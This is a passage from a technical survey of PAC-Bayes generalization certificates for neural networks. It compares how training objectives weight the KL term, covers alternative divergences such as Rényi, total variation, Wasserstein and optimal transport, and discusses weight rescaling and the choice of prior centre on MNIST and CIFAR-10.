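The gradient of each of these bounds is a weighted sum of two parts, the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of K. The ratio of the two weights determines the direction. For the exact bound, García-Pérez and colleagues obtain the ratio by implicit differentiation, which means differentiating the equation kl(p||q) = K without first solving it for q. The weight on the loss, relative to a weight of 1 on K, is

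log( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ),

where q is now the certificate. With this expression one can minimise the exact bound by gradient descent and needs no closed formula. They call the resulting objective f_mb, after Maurer's bound. Germain and colleagues had used a similar method for linear classifiers in 2009, but García-Pérez and colleagues think later researchers overlooked it.

The f_rts run ends with a cross-entropy loss of 0.050 and a divergence term K of about 0.065. At these values, a training step that raises K by 0.01 must lower the loss by 0.0074 to keep the exact bound level, compared with 0.0090 for the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound and 0.0130 for the quadratic bound. Training with the quadratic formula therefore penalizes movement away from the prior much more than necessary, and the posterior stays too close to the prior.

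These figures are for a certificate on the cross-entropy. For a certificate on the classification error, a fall of only about 0.0033 in the cross-entropy would be enough, if the error falls in proportion to the cross-entropy. By that standard, all three objectives, including the one based on the exact bound, penalise the divergence too heavily, by factors of roughly two to four.

### Three experiments on MNIST

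García-Pérez and colleagues tested this reasoning on their ten-digit network. Besides f_mb, they trained with f_pbq, which comes from the quadratic bound, and f_rts, which comes from the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound. In the first experiment they applied all three to the bounded cross-entropy.

In the second, they targeted the classification error. Error and loss stayed roughly proportional during training, so they estimated the ratio of error to loss from running averages and used the loss times this ratio as a differentiable stand-in for the error.

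In the third, they kept this correction and also multiplied the objective's divergence term by a coefficient, which they tuned separately for each objective. The table gives the certificates for classification error, with the divergence values in brackets.

| Experiment | f_pbq | f_rts | f_mb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded cross-entropy as the target | 42.5% (0.033) | 33.5% (0.065) | 35.6% (0.052) |
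| Classification error as the target | 34.5% (0.083) | 32.9% (0.164) | 32.5% (0.136) |
| The same, with a tuned coefficient | 31.5% (0.107) | 31.5% (0.117) | 31.5% (0.114) |

In the first row, the choice of objective appears to change the error bound by nine points. But f_mb uses the exact bound, and its error bound is still two points higher than that of f_rts. f_mb minimises the cross-entropy bound and does reach the lowest value, but only slightly, with 0.165 compared with 0.167 for f_rts and 0.171 for f_pbq. The cross-entropy bounds differ by less than 0.01, while the error bounds differ by up to nine points.

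García-Pérez and colleagues explain the success of f_rts by saying that its formula, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound, gives the divergence less weight than the exact bound does. But according to the trade-offs worked out above, the formula gives the divergence more weight, so it is unclear why f_rts ended up with the larger divergence. The width of the prior may have contributed, because the team tried a range of widths.

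Changing the target lowered all three certificates, and f_pbq's fell by eight points. The divergence terms rose to about two and a half times their earlier values, as expected if the original objectives had kept the posteriors too close to the prior. The cross-entropy certificates got worse, also as expected, because training no longer optimized them. The figures in this row are averages over ten random seeds, and two standard deviations are 2.1 points for f_pbq and about half a point for the other two. The difference between f_rts and f_mb is too small to mean much.

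### The coefficient on the divergence

In the third row, the differences between the formulas disappear. This should happen because, at any given posterior, the gradients of two objectives differ in direction only through the ratio of their two weights. Multiplying the divergence term of one objective by the right coefficient makes the ratios equal. So at any minimum of the better objective, where its gradient is zero, some coefficient makes the gradient of the worse objective zero too. García-Pérez and colleagues assume without proof that a good minimum of the better objective will also be a minimum of the worse one.

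Some of the formulas already weight the divergence term implicitly. Minimising the lambda bound for a fixed λ is the same as minimising the training loss plus the divergence term divided by λ. The same holds for Catoni's bound, with a fixed a in place of λ. The objective f_bbb, which Blundell and colleagues (2015) took from Bayesian learning rather than from a bound, is the training loss plus the divergence term times a constant that the user chooses.

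Trying many coefficients does not weaken the certificate, because the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds for all posteriors at once.

Most earlier work used a coefficient below 1, usually picked by trial and error, to stop the divergence from dominating the training. Too small a coefficient can raise the certificate. For the convolutional network on MNIST with a prior centred on random weights, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried a very small coefficient, which their paper gives as 0.001 in one place and 0.0001 in another. With f_quad, the randomised network's test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but the certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%.

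García-Pérez and colleagues found that the best coefficient can also be greater than 1. They do not list the coefficients used for the third row, but the divergence terms suggest whether tuning raised or lowered each one. The divergence term rose for f_pbq and fell for the other two, and all three ended between 0.107 and 0.117.

Tuning also lowered the certificate of f_mb by a point, although f_mb should already have had the right weights. Its estimate of the classification error is only approximate, so the weights could still be improved.

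Results on CIFAR-10 also fit the view that the formula acts mainly through how heavily it penalises the divergence. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained three networks on this dataset, using priors centred on weights trained on part of the data. In all six comparisons, f_classic, which comes from Pinsker's bound, gave a lower certificate than f_quad, which comes from the quadratic bound. For the deepest network with the better prior, the certificates were 16.7% and 18.1%. At the final values of the f_quad run for that network, f_classic penalises a small increase in the divergence nearly twice as heavily as f_quad does. The f_classic posterior therefore stayed closer to a prior that was already good, which lowered its certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest instead that f_classic did better because Pinsker's bound is tighter for risks above 25%. This explains the results less well,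 because the training formula uses the risk of the bounded cross-entropy, and the certificates for that risk were at most 13%, where the quadratic bound is tighter.

### What remains after tuning

The MNIST experiments by García-Pérez and colleagues give a rough limit on how much of the gap is due to the formula. A poor choice of objective raised the certified error by up to 11 points, from 31.5% to 42.5%. A better objective removed all of that increase without a new inequality, but the certificate was still 31.5% whichever formula they used.

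Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reached almost the same figure, 31.6%, with the quadratic formula and no coefficient, tuning their learning rates, momentum and prior widths instead. The two groups' results were within a tenth of a point of each other despite different formulas and tuning, which suggests that about 31.5% is close to the lowest bound this architecture can reach with a prior centred on random weights and independent normal noise on each weight. However, both groups used similar gradient methods, which could have stopped short of a better bound in the same way. At 31.6%, the certificate was still 22 points above the randomised network's test error.

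### Attempts to beat the binary kl

None of the formulas so far is tighter than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, if we ignore its factor of 2√n. One could hope for an inequality tighter than the binary kl.

One approach keeps the proof and changes the comparator, the convex function that compares training error with true risk. Hellström and Guedj (2023) study this choice in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*. A comparator that grows faster as the two errors move apart would tighten the bound if the right-hand side stayed the same, but it also increases a term there that measures how far a sample average can stray by chance. They show that the best compromise is the function that describes how quickly the probability of a large deviation shrinks as the sample grows. For losses between 0 and 1, this function is the binary kl. Foong and colleagues had already proved that no comparator can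 improve on it by more than log(2√n)/n.

For MNIST, removing that term entirely would lower the 33.5% certificate by less than 0.02 percentage points. Hellström and Guedj compared the kl bound with Pinsker's over a grid of training losses and divergences, without training any networks. The kl bound had the clearest advantage at small training losses and where Pinsker's bound becomes trivial. Their new bounds are for losses without an upper limit, whereas classification error cannot exceed 100%.

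*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) uses a different proof, based on a betting game. A gambler bets, one example at a time, against the claim that a predictor's average loss is μ. The gambler starts with one unit of money and never goes into debt. If the claim is true, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. We can therefore rule out every μ for which a good betting strategy would have brought the gambler's wealth to 1/δ. The PAC-Bayes version averages the logarithm of the wealth over the posterior and bounds this average using the usual KL divergence. The resulting bound holds for all sample sizes at once, and it implies Maurer's bound up to a constant inside the logarithm.

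The betting method can improve little on the kl bound for classification error. When every loss is 0 or 1, the logarithm of the best achievable wealth is exactly n times the binary kl, so for a single network the method reduces to the kl bound. Its remaining advantage is that it averages the kl over the draws of the weights, whereas Maurer's bound takes the kl of the averaged errors. If all draws have the same training error, the two bounds give the same certificate, apart from a tiny difference in the confidence term.

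Jang and colleagues ran their main experiments on simulated problems with a finite set of parameter values, where their intervals were consistently narrower than Maurer's. They report no such gain for a neural network. For continuous parameters, such as a network's weights, they use a sampling method that multiplies the right-hand side of the bound by e, about 2.7. This would raise the 33.5% certificate to about 46% if all the draws had the same training error. They also suggest drawing the weights around n² times, which is 3.6 billion draws for MNIST.

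A third idea is to exploit low variance in the losses. The kl bound is nearly as tight as possible when a loss takes only the values 0 and 1, but it can be quite loose when most losses lie in between. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, split each three-valued loss at its middle value into a part above and a part below. Each part takes only two values, so they apply the kl bound to each and combine the results.

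The difference between a classifier's error and a fixed reference classifier's error on an example is a three-valued loss. It is −1, 0 or 1, and mostly 0 if the two classifiers usually agree. In simulations with 100 samples, Wu and Seldin found that the ordinary kl bound was best when the middle value never occurred and fell behind as that value became common. They also tested linear classifiers and majority votes on small public datasets, but not neural networks. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) extends the splitting to losses with any finite number of values, as part of a method that updates the prior in stages.

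Splitting the loss has no direct use for the certificates discussed here. Ordinary classification error already takes only two values, and bounding the difference from a reference classifier helps only if the reference is good and does not depend on the data used for the certificate. Getting such a reference requires training data, as does centring the prior on trained weights.

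## Does another measure of distance between prior and posterior close the gap?

In six of the seven MNIST breakdowns above, the KL divergence added more to the certificate than the noise did, and changing the formula around it helped little. The divergence enters the bound at the change-of-measure step of the proof, which limits how far an average under the posterior can exceed a related average under the prior. Other inequalities can set such a limit using other measures of distance, some of which stay small where KL is large, but these inequalities need a larger constant or a stronger assumption about the loss.

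### When the KL divergence is large

KL(Q||P) is large when the posterior often produces weights that are very improbable under the prior. For two normal distributions with the same width σ and centres a distance D apart, the formula given earlier reduces to D²/(2σ²), so doubling the distance or halving the shared width quadruples KL. If only the posterior shrinks towards a point, KL grows without limit, even if the centres coincide. KL is infinite if the posterior gives any probability to a region where the prior gives none.

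An infinite KL is easy to avoid, though papers that propose alternatives often stress it. Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, give an example with 200 linear classifiers trained on the ADULT census data. Their prior covers only the few best classifiers and their posterior covers all 200, so KL is infinite. They also tried mixing a small share of a uniform prior into the original one. Even with the smallest share they tried, 10⁻¹⁰⁰, every classifier has a prior probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰⁰/200, which limits KL to about 236. Dividing by 60,000 examples gives a divergence term of 0.004. The normal distributions that researchers use for network weights cover the whole space, so their KL is finite and only its size matters.

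### Rényi, chi-squared and other f-divergences

An *f-divergence* takes the ratio of Q's density to P's, applies a convex function f to it and averages the result over the prior. KL is the case f(x) = x·log x. The chi-squared divergence, χ², uses f(x) = (x − 1)². The *Rényi divergence* belongs to a closely related family with a free parameter α, called its order:

D_α(Q||P) = log( ∫ Q^α P^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

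Bégin and colleagues derived PAC-Bayes bounds with Rényi divergences in 2016. The Rényi divergence of order α increases with α and approaches KL as α approaches 1. At orders above 1, it is never smaller than KL and is infinite whenever KL is. For two normal distributions of equal width, it is α times as large as KL.

The chi-squared divergence is much larger still, since 1 + χ² is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2. Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network had a KL of 5,144, so its χ² is at least e⁵¹⁴⁴ − 1, a number with more than 2,200 digits. A bound is useless for such a posterior unless χ² appears only inside a logarithm. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* that the chi-squared bounds Alquier and Guedj published in 2018 grow with 1/δ instead of log(1/δ), which at δ = 0.025 means 40 instead of 3.7. Alquier and Guedj wanted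 bounds for losses with no upper limit, which aren't needed for classification error because it can't exceed 1.

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, use these divergences differently. They start from the *data-processing inequality*, which states that passing two distributions through the same operation never increases the divergence between them. Their operation reduces everything to a single yes-or-no question: did the held-out bound fail for the chosen classifier? If the classifier comes from the prior, independently of the data, the answer is yes with probability at most δ. The inequality then limits the probability of failure when the choice depends on the data. For a finite set of classifiers, the Rényi version replaces the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with

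( log(1/P_min) + log(1/δ)·α/(α − 1) ) / n,

where P_min is the prior probability of the least probable classifier. As α grows, the factor α/(α − 1) approaches 1. With a uniform prior, the result is then the union bound in its kl form, without the 2√n in the confidence term.

Guan and colleagues tested their bounds on 50 classifiers with two weights each, using between 100 and 1,600 examples. At 100 examples and δ = 0.025, the right-hand side is 0.076 for very large α, 0.106 for the PAC-Bayes bound applied to a single classifier, and 0.113 for the chi-squared version. This is an improvement on a small problem, but it comes entirely from removing log(2√n)/n, which is only about 0.0001 for MNIST. The formula no longer contains a distance between a particular posterior and the prior. For a network, log(1/P_min) is at least the logarithm of the number of possible networks, the same quantity that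 made the union bound vacuous.

### Total variation

The *total variation* distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1, even when the distributions don't overlap.

Amit, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds*, proved a bound that uses it. They start from a *uniform convergence* bound, a limit u on the difference between true and training error that holds for every network in the family at once. The classical bounds based on the VC dimension are of this type. With TV for the total variation distance, their result is

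true risk ≤ training error + √( u²·TV + log(2n/δ)/(2(n − 1)) ).

This multiplies the classical bound by roughly the square root of TV. The looseness therefore comes mainly from the classical bound instead of KL, and the classical bound is usually vacuous for neural networks. Amit and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a version without the uniform assumption might give useful bounds for large models.

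Total variation distance (TV) cannot be small for a network that has learned anything from a data-free prior, although a small TV could in principle make a bad classical bound useful. Because an error rate lies between 0 and 1, the average training errors under prior and posterior differ by at most TV. In Dziugaite and Roy's binary task, the training error is near 50% under the prior and 2.8% under the posterior of the 600-unit network. TV is therefore at least 0.47, and the classical bound shrinks by at most 31%.

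Beck and colleagues express u as twice the Rademacher complexity plus a small term. The complexity measures how well the networks in a family can match their errors to a random pattern of coin flips, and it is at most about one half. Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit architecture fitted random labels with a training error of 0.7%, so its complexity is close to the maximum and u is close to 1. Even at a TV of 0.47, the certificate would be about 70%, which is worse than guessing.

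The actual TV is probably much closer to 1. If the network's whole KL of 5,144 came from moving the centre of a normal distribution, the two centres would be 101 standard deviations apart, and TV would differ from 1 by less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

### A divergence that combines KL and total variation

Kuzborskij and colleagues introduced a divergence that avoids the uniform convergence assumption. They named it ZCP after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, who had used a similar quantity in online learning, where an algorithm makes decisions one at a time. If r is the ratio of Q's density to P's, then

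D_ZCP = average over P of |r − 1|·√( log(1 + c²(r − 1)²) ),

where c depends on n and δ. In the simplest version of their bound, c is √(2n)/δ and D_ZCP replaces the square root of KL. Apart from logarithmic factors, D_ZCP is at most √(KL·TV) + TV. Because TV never exceeds 1, the new bound is never worse than the usual one *in order*, meaning up to constants and logarithms.

KL·TV can be much smaller than KL when a small part of the posterior lies where the prior has almost no mass. In one example, a draw from the posterior comes from the prior with probability 1 − p and otherwise from a normal distribution 1/p times as wide. At p = 0.01, KL is at least 48.7, while KL·TV is at most 0.5. The wide draws make up only 1% of the posterior, but they make KL large because they are extremely improbable under the prior.

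By contrast, nearly all of a trained network's posterior mass has moved away from the prior. Kuzborskij and colleagues report no experiments with neural networks, but their formulas can be applied to the 600-unit network. If we again assume that the KL of 5,144 comes entirely from moving the centre, TV is almost 1 and gives no saving. The main term of the simplest bound is then 2√(KL/n), which is 2.8 times the corresponding term in Pinsker's bound, √(KL/(2n)). The resulting certificate is about 69%, compared with 24.5% for Pinsker's bound.

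There is also a version for the binary kl, which needs both D_ZCP and a Rényi divergence. With the Rényi order set to 1 + 1/log n, as in the paper's large-sample results, it gives a bound of about 17.5%, compared with 16.1% for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. So even in its better form, the new divergence gives a slightly looser bound for this kind of posterior.

### Wasserstein distances

KL and the other divergences above compare densities at each point and ignore how far apart the points are. Two very narrow distributions that don't overlap are about as different as possible in total variation, whether their centres are a millimetre or a mile apart. The *Wasserstein-1 distance* does take this separation into account. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions of equal width, it is the distance between their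 centres. It stays finite when a distribution shrinks to a point, so it can compare two single settings of the weights.

A small Wasserstein distance is useful only if nearby weights have similar errors. Amit and colleagues therefore assume that the squared difference between true and training error is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most K times the distance between two weight settings. Their bound replaces u²·TV in the total variation bound with K times the Wasserstein distance. It shrinks at the usual rate with more data only if K falls in proportion to 1/n. Viallard and colleagues derived other Wasserstein-1 bounds in 2023 and proposed learning algorithms that minimise a Wasserstein objective instead of KL.

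For neural networks, K is the main obstacle. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, note that the known upper bounds on K are very loose. The most common one multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, and this product can grow exponentially with depth. A more basic problem is that the classification error has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps whenever even a tiny change in the weights moves an image across a decision boundary. A Wasserstein bound therefore needs a smooth substitute for the error.

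Amit and colleagues worked out all the constants for linear regression with ten weights and a loss between 0 and 1. They kept the posterior's standard deviation at 0.001 and tried two priors. The table shows their results for 400 examples.

| Prior's standard deviation | Test loss | Uniform convergence bound | Wasserstein bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 3.32 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
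| 0.0001 | 0.021 | 3.32 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

The Wasserstein bound is tighter than the KL bound in the second row, where the prior is ten times narrower than the posterior. Nearly all of the KL divergence in that row comes from the mismatch in width, which adds about 47 per weight. But researchers choose the prior, and one who planned to use KL would not choose this one. When each method uses whichever of the two priors gives it the tighter bound, KL gives 0.21 and Wasserstein gives 0.39.

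### General optimal-transport distances

Beck and colleagues allow any *optimal-transport distance*. The researcher chooses a cost for moving probability from one weight setting to another, and the distance is the lowest average cost of turning the prior into the posterior. If the cost is the ordinary distance r, the result is Wasserstein-1. If every move costs 1, however short, the result is total variation. A concave cost, such as √r or log(1 + r), makes long moves relatively cheap. With OT for the chosen distance, the bound is

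true risk ≤ training error + √( Cₙ·OT + log(n/δ)/(2(n − 1)) ).

The constant Cₙ must be large enough that, for any two weight settings, the squared gaps between true and training error differ by at most Cₙ times the transport cost between the settings. The equivalent KL bound has the coefficient 1/(2(n − 1)) and needs no such condition.

Their theorem for Wasserstein-p distances, which use the p-th power of the distance as the transport cost, requires that the loss change by at most a constant times that power. This condition is especially strong when p is above 1. If the path between two weight settings is divided into k equal steps, the total change allowed is proportional to k^(1−p), which goes to zero as k grows. The loss must therefore be constant over any connected region, such as a ball, and can vary only if the possible weight settings are separate points. The constant in the theorem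 also falls only as 1/√n, so its part of the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving that part takes 16 times as many examples, whereas halving a KL bound of this type takes about four times as many.

### Where optimal transport beat KL

Beck and colleagues first compared the bounds on a synthetic regression problem with two weights. They drew inputs uniformly from a disc of radius 1 and produced each output from the true weights, 0.5 and −0.5, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The possible weights formed a finite grid between −1 and 1, and the priors and posteriors were normal distributions restricted to this grid. They used a bounded loss and changed one thing at a time:

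- With more examples, all the bounds fell at a similar rate.
- As they moved the centre of the prior away from a posterior concentrated near the true weights, KL rose sharply. The KL bound often remained competitive, because its coefficient is smaller than those of the other bounds.
- Moving the centre of the posterior instead had much the same effect.
- As they narrowed both distributions together, the KL bound went from being the tightest to being infinite at standard deviations of 0.05 and below. The transport bounds stayed meaningful.

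Beck and colleagues explain that the KL values in the last comparison were infinite because the prior's probabilities became too small for the computer to represent. The true KL is finite. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 0.05 and centres 1 apart, it is 200, and working with logarithms of the probabilities would avoid the overflow. More concave costs generally gave tighter bounds, possibly because much of the probability had to move a long way.

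Their second experiment uses a model closer to a neural network. The task is to tell 3s from 5s in Pendigits, a public collection of handwritten digits recorded with a pen. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the data, then froze it and used it only to turn each digit into a list of features. The certificate covers a linear classifier on top of these features. The prior is a normal distribution centred on classifier weights trained on the same 40%. They used another 30% of the data to train a second set of weights and compute the bounds. They moved the posterior's centre along the line from the first set of weights (t = 0) through the second (t = 1) to t = 1.5, keeping the posterior as wide as the prior.

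If D is the distance between the two sets of weights, the Wasserstein distance is tD and KL is t²D²/(2σ²), which grows with the square of the shift. KL was larger than the Wasserstein distance even at small shifts, but it has a smaller coefficient in the bound, so it gave the tighter bound until t reached about 0.8. Beyond that point the transport bounds were tighter, including at the trained weights.

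This crossing point depends on a number that Beck and colleagues do not report. Their coefficient for the transport bounds comes from a theorem about the VC dimension, which states only that some constant exists. Amit and colleagues, who use the same theorem, knew of no explicit value for the constant in the literature. Other VC bounds have explicit constants, but also an extra logarithmic factor. Apart from a tiny difference in the confidence terms, the KL and Wasserstein-1 bounds cross at

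t = 4σ²(n − 1)·Cₙ/D.

The crossing point is proportional to the constant, so doubling the constant would move it from 0.8 to 1.6, beyond the tested range. The crossing point also grows with σ², so widening both distributions by 41% would have the same effect on these two terms. A researcher who wanted a good KL bound would tune that width.

The Wasserstein and concave-cost curves for Pendigits are also not established certificates. As Beck and colleagues explain in their supplement, the VC argument directly gives a valid coefficient only for total variation. Other costs need a limit on how fast the error can change with the weights. A linear classifier's classification error can jump as its weights change, so it has no such limit for any cost that shrinks to zero with distance. Even if the curves were valid certificates, they would show an advantage only over a Pinsker-type KL bound, and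 only for the last layer of a network whose other weights the certificate treats as fixed.

### The same function from different weights

When applied to weights, all of these distances can reflect differences that don't affect a network's error. The error depends only on the function the network computes, and many different weight settings compute the same function.

Rouchouse and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one hidden neuron:

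f(x) = w₂·max(w₁x, 0).

The function max(·, 0) is called ReLU, and it is the usual non-linearity in the networks discussed here. Multiplying w₁ by a positive number λ and dividing w₂ by λ leaves every output unchanged. Suppose that the prior is normal around zero with variance 1 for both weights, and that the posterior has mean 1 and variance 1 for both. After rescaling, the means are λ and 1/λ and the variances are λ² and 1/λ². The KL divergence becomes

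λ² + 1/λ² − 1.

It is 1 at λ = 1, about 99 at λ = 10 and about 9,999 at λ = 100. The training error and the true risk do not change with λ, so the certificate can get worse without limit while the predictions stay the same.

A PAC-Bayes bound may be tightened by measuring the KL divergence between the prior's and posterior's distributions over functions instead of weights. Because the weights determine the function, the data-processing inequality implies that the divergence over functions is never larger than the divergence over weights. The bound remains valid because the errors depend on the weights only through the function, so the change-of-measure step also works for functions.

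Rouchouse and colleagues consider a representation between a network's weights and the function it computes, consisting of the signs of the weights and the product of the weights along every path from input to output. Rescaling a neuron changes neither. Nobody knows how to compute the divergence between prior and posterior in this representation for real networks. A product of normally distributed weights is not normally distributed, and paths that share a weight are not independent, so the divergence has no simple formula. The number of paths is also very large, about 2.8 billion for a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 600 units and ten outputs, even without biases.

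The data processing inequality does not hold for Wasserstein distances, which can increase when networks are represented by path products and signs instead of weights. Rouchouse and colleagues give the example of two one-neuron networks, one with weights (3, 3) and the other with weights (0, 0). The distance between them, measured by adding up the differences in each coordinate, is 6 in weights but 11 in path products and signs.

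### Choosing the best rescaling

A more practical option is to keep computing the KL between distributions over weights, and to find the rescaling of the posterior that makes it smallest. This needs no new theorem, because the rescaled posterior is another posterior with the same errors and the ordinary bound holds for all posteriors at once. Rescaling the prior as well would not reduce the KL further, because every rescaling has an inverse.

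For a normal prior centred on zero, Rouchouse and colleagues proved that KL is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of the rescaling factors, so it has a single minimum. They also proved that their algorithm converges to this minimum. The algorithm updates one neuron at a time while holding its neighbours fixed. For each neuron, it computes C, the sum of the average squared incoming weights, and A, the same sum for the outgoing weights, both adjusted for the current scale of the neighbouring neurons. If the neuron has as many incoming as outgoing weights, the best factor for the prior is (C/A)^(1/4). Applying this factor to the prior is equivalent to dividing the posterior's incoming weights by it and multiplying the posterior's outgoing weights by it. If the numbers of weights differ, the factor comes from a quadratic equation. In a layered network, the algorithm can update all the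 odd layers together and then all the even ones.

The tests used fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and ordinary test errors between 1.9% and 4.2%. They also included a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million weights and a test error of 14%. Rescaling typically made the KL divergence about four times smaller. Because the divergence appears under a square root in the Pinsker-type bound used, the bounds fell by about half, and some went from vacuous to non-vacuous.

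These starting points left a lot of room for improvement. On MNIST, the prior had a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, and the posterior had one of 0.03 around the trained weights. This difference in width alone adds about 3.0 per weight to KL. For a hidden neuron with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, that comes to 2,388, leaving the weights' means aside. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 widens the incoming noise to 0.3 and narrows the outgoing noise to 0.003. Each incoming weight then adds 0.75, and each of the ten outgoing weights adds 5.3. The total falls to about 640, just over a quarter of its original value. However, giving the prior a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1 would lower the total to about 595 without rescaling.

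A better choice of prior width may therefore give part of the improvement on MNIST, and Dziugaite and Roy's method already includes choosing that width. The CIFAR-10 experiment varied the prior's standard deviation between 0.01 and 1, but the fourfold reduction is for typical settings, not necessarily the best one.

A stronger reason to expect less from rescaling in the certificates discussed earlier is that Dziugaite and Roy, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and García-Pérez and colleagues all adjusted the posterior's means and variances by gradient descent on a bound. Rescaling a neuron turns one normal posterior with independent weights into another with the same training loss, so gradient descent could already make any rescaling that lowered KL. Where the bound's gradient is zero, KL has zero slope in every rescaling direction. If the prior is also centred on zero, convexity then means that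 no rescaling can lower KL. In practice, training stops before reaching such a point, and these groups centred their data-free priors on random starting weights, which the convexity proof doesn't cover. Rescaling may therefore still help somewhat, but the fourfold reduction comes from posteriors that hadn't been trained to have a low bound.

### Redundancy that rescaling leaves in place

Like rescaling, swapping two hidden neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but Rouchouse and colleagues do not correct for swaps. A layer of 600 neurons has 600! possible orders. If the prior treats all the neurons alike, as one centred on zero does, one could replace the posterior with an equal mixture over every order without changing its errors. This would lower KL by at most log(600!), or about 3,242. With 55,000 training images, KL divided by the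 number of images would fall by up to 0.059, which is large compared with the 0.094 for Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network. That network could not have achieved the full reduction, because its prior was centred on particular random weights and so already distinguished the neurons. For a prior centred on zero, the reduction is hard to compute because the mixture has 600! components.

Weights can also differ in ways that never affect a prediction. A ReLU neuron whose input is negative for every image always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights have no effect. Multiplying all the final outputs by the same positive number changes the function but not which output is largest, so the classification error stays the same. These differences can all add to the KL divergence between weight distributions. The best rescaling gives only an upper limit on the divergence between functions. Without a way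 to compute or closely estimate the divergence between functions, nobody can tell how much of the weight divergence left after rescaling is redundant.

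## How much depends on where the prior is centred?

Most of the MNIST certificates discussed so far use priors centred on random weights, and the KL divergence is the largest term in many of them. Researchers can lower it by choosing a better prior, which for normal distributions means a better centre and width.

### Distance, width and the price of tuning

If every weight has the same prior variance λ, the distance D between the centres of the prior and the posterior contributes D²/(2λ) to the KL formula given earlier. A wider prior lowers this term, but a prior much wider than the posterior raises the other terms. For a fixed posterior, the λ that minimises the KL is the average of (μᵢ − mᵢ)² + sᵢ over all the weights, where μᵢ and sᵢ are the posterior mean and variance of a weight and mᵢ is its prior mean.

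The KL divergence is very sensitive to the prior variance λ because every weight contributes to the divergence. Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network has 471,000 weights, so a λ 10% above the best value would add about 1,000 to the divergence if the posterior stayed the same. The network's total divergence was only 5,144.

The best prior variance depends on the posterior and therefore on the data, but the prior must not depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy solve this with a union bound. They restrict the variance λ to the values 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, and give the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability δ. These shares add up to 1, so the bound holds for all the values at once. At λ = 0.0025, where their search starts, j is about 370 and the union bound has the same effect as adding 12 to KL. Neighbouring values differ by 1%, so rounding λ to the nearest one adds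 at most about 3 more.

Langford and Caruana had added the same kind of correction to their bound for choosing the prior's width. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven prior widths and kept the run with the best certificate without adding a correction. They argue that a correction would hardly matter, because even allowing for 42 million combinations of settings would add less than 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the bound. García-Pérez and colleagues tried prior standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08 and mention no correction. Only choices that change the prior need a correction, since the bound already covers every posterior. For certificates computed from 60,000 images, a choice among 1,000 priors would add about 0.0001 to the right-hand side.

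### Zero or random weights

Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the network's random starting weights instead of on zero, the obvious choice for someone who knows nothing about the data. They did so because the starting weights already distinguish the hidden neurons, whose order makes no difference to the function. With a zero centre, part of the divergence comes from singling out the order that the trained network happens to have. They expected gradient descent to leave the initial order mostly intact. They report that the random centre gave much better bounds than zero, but give no figures for the comparison.

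Centring the prior on the random starting weights also gives a smaller distance than centring it on zero. Dziugaite and Roy drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. For the 600-unit network, the squares of these weights add up to about 580. With a zero-centred prior of variance 0.0025, the distance term before training would be about 117,000, or 2.1 per training image. With the prior centred on the starting weights, it would be zero. The search could reduce the zero-centred term by widening the prior and shrinking weights that do not matter, but the reduction would have to be large.

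Training moves the weights much less than this. A divergence of 5,144 implies that the posterior means ended at most 0.15 prior standard deviations, in root mean square, from where they started.

### The seed matters little

A random centre contains no information about digits. In the ten-seed experiments of García-Pérez and colleagues on MNIST, the network at the centre of the prior had an average error of 89.9%, about what guessing would give. Two standard deviations of this error across the seeds came to 4.2 percentage points. The certificates varied much less, by about half a point for two of the three objectives and by 2.1 points for f_pbq. Each seed also changed the order of the training images, so these figures include variation from that too.

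On CIFAR-10, the larger four-layer network trained with f_mb had certificates of 75.8% ± 0.5 points, from priors whose error was 89.5% ± 1.8 points. García-Pérez and colleagues infer that good solutions are spread fairly evenly through weight space, and that the divergence penalty confines the search to a very small region around the starting point. If so, one random centre is about as good as another, and trying many seeds would help little. Given the spread across seeds for the better MNIST objectives, choosing the best of ten would typically lower the certificate by about half a point.

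### Training the centre on part of the data

A centre that contains information about the task has to be learned from data. In 2007, Ambroladze and colleagues proposed the standard method, which splits the training set, uses one part to find a good prior, and computes the certificate from the other. The PAC-Bayes theorem still applies, because the prior is independent of the examples used for the certificate. In the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) sets out, the training error is then measured only on the second part, and m, the number of examples in that part, replaces n. The posterior can still be trained on all the data. The drawback is that m is a smaller denominator than n, and Ambroladze and colleagues found that the better prior did not always make up for this.

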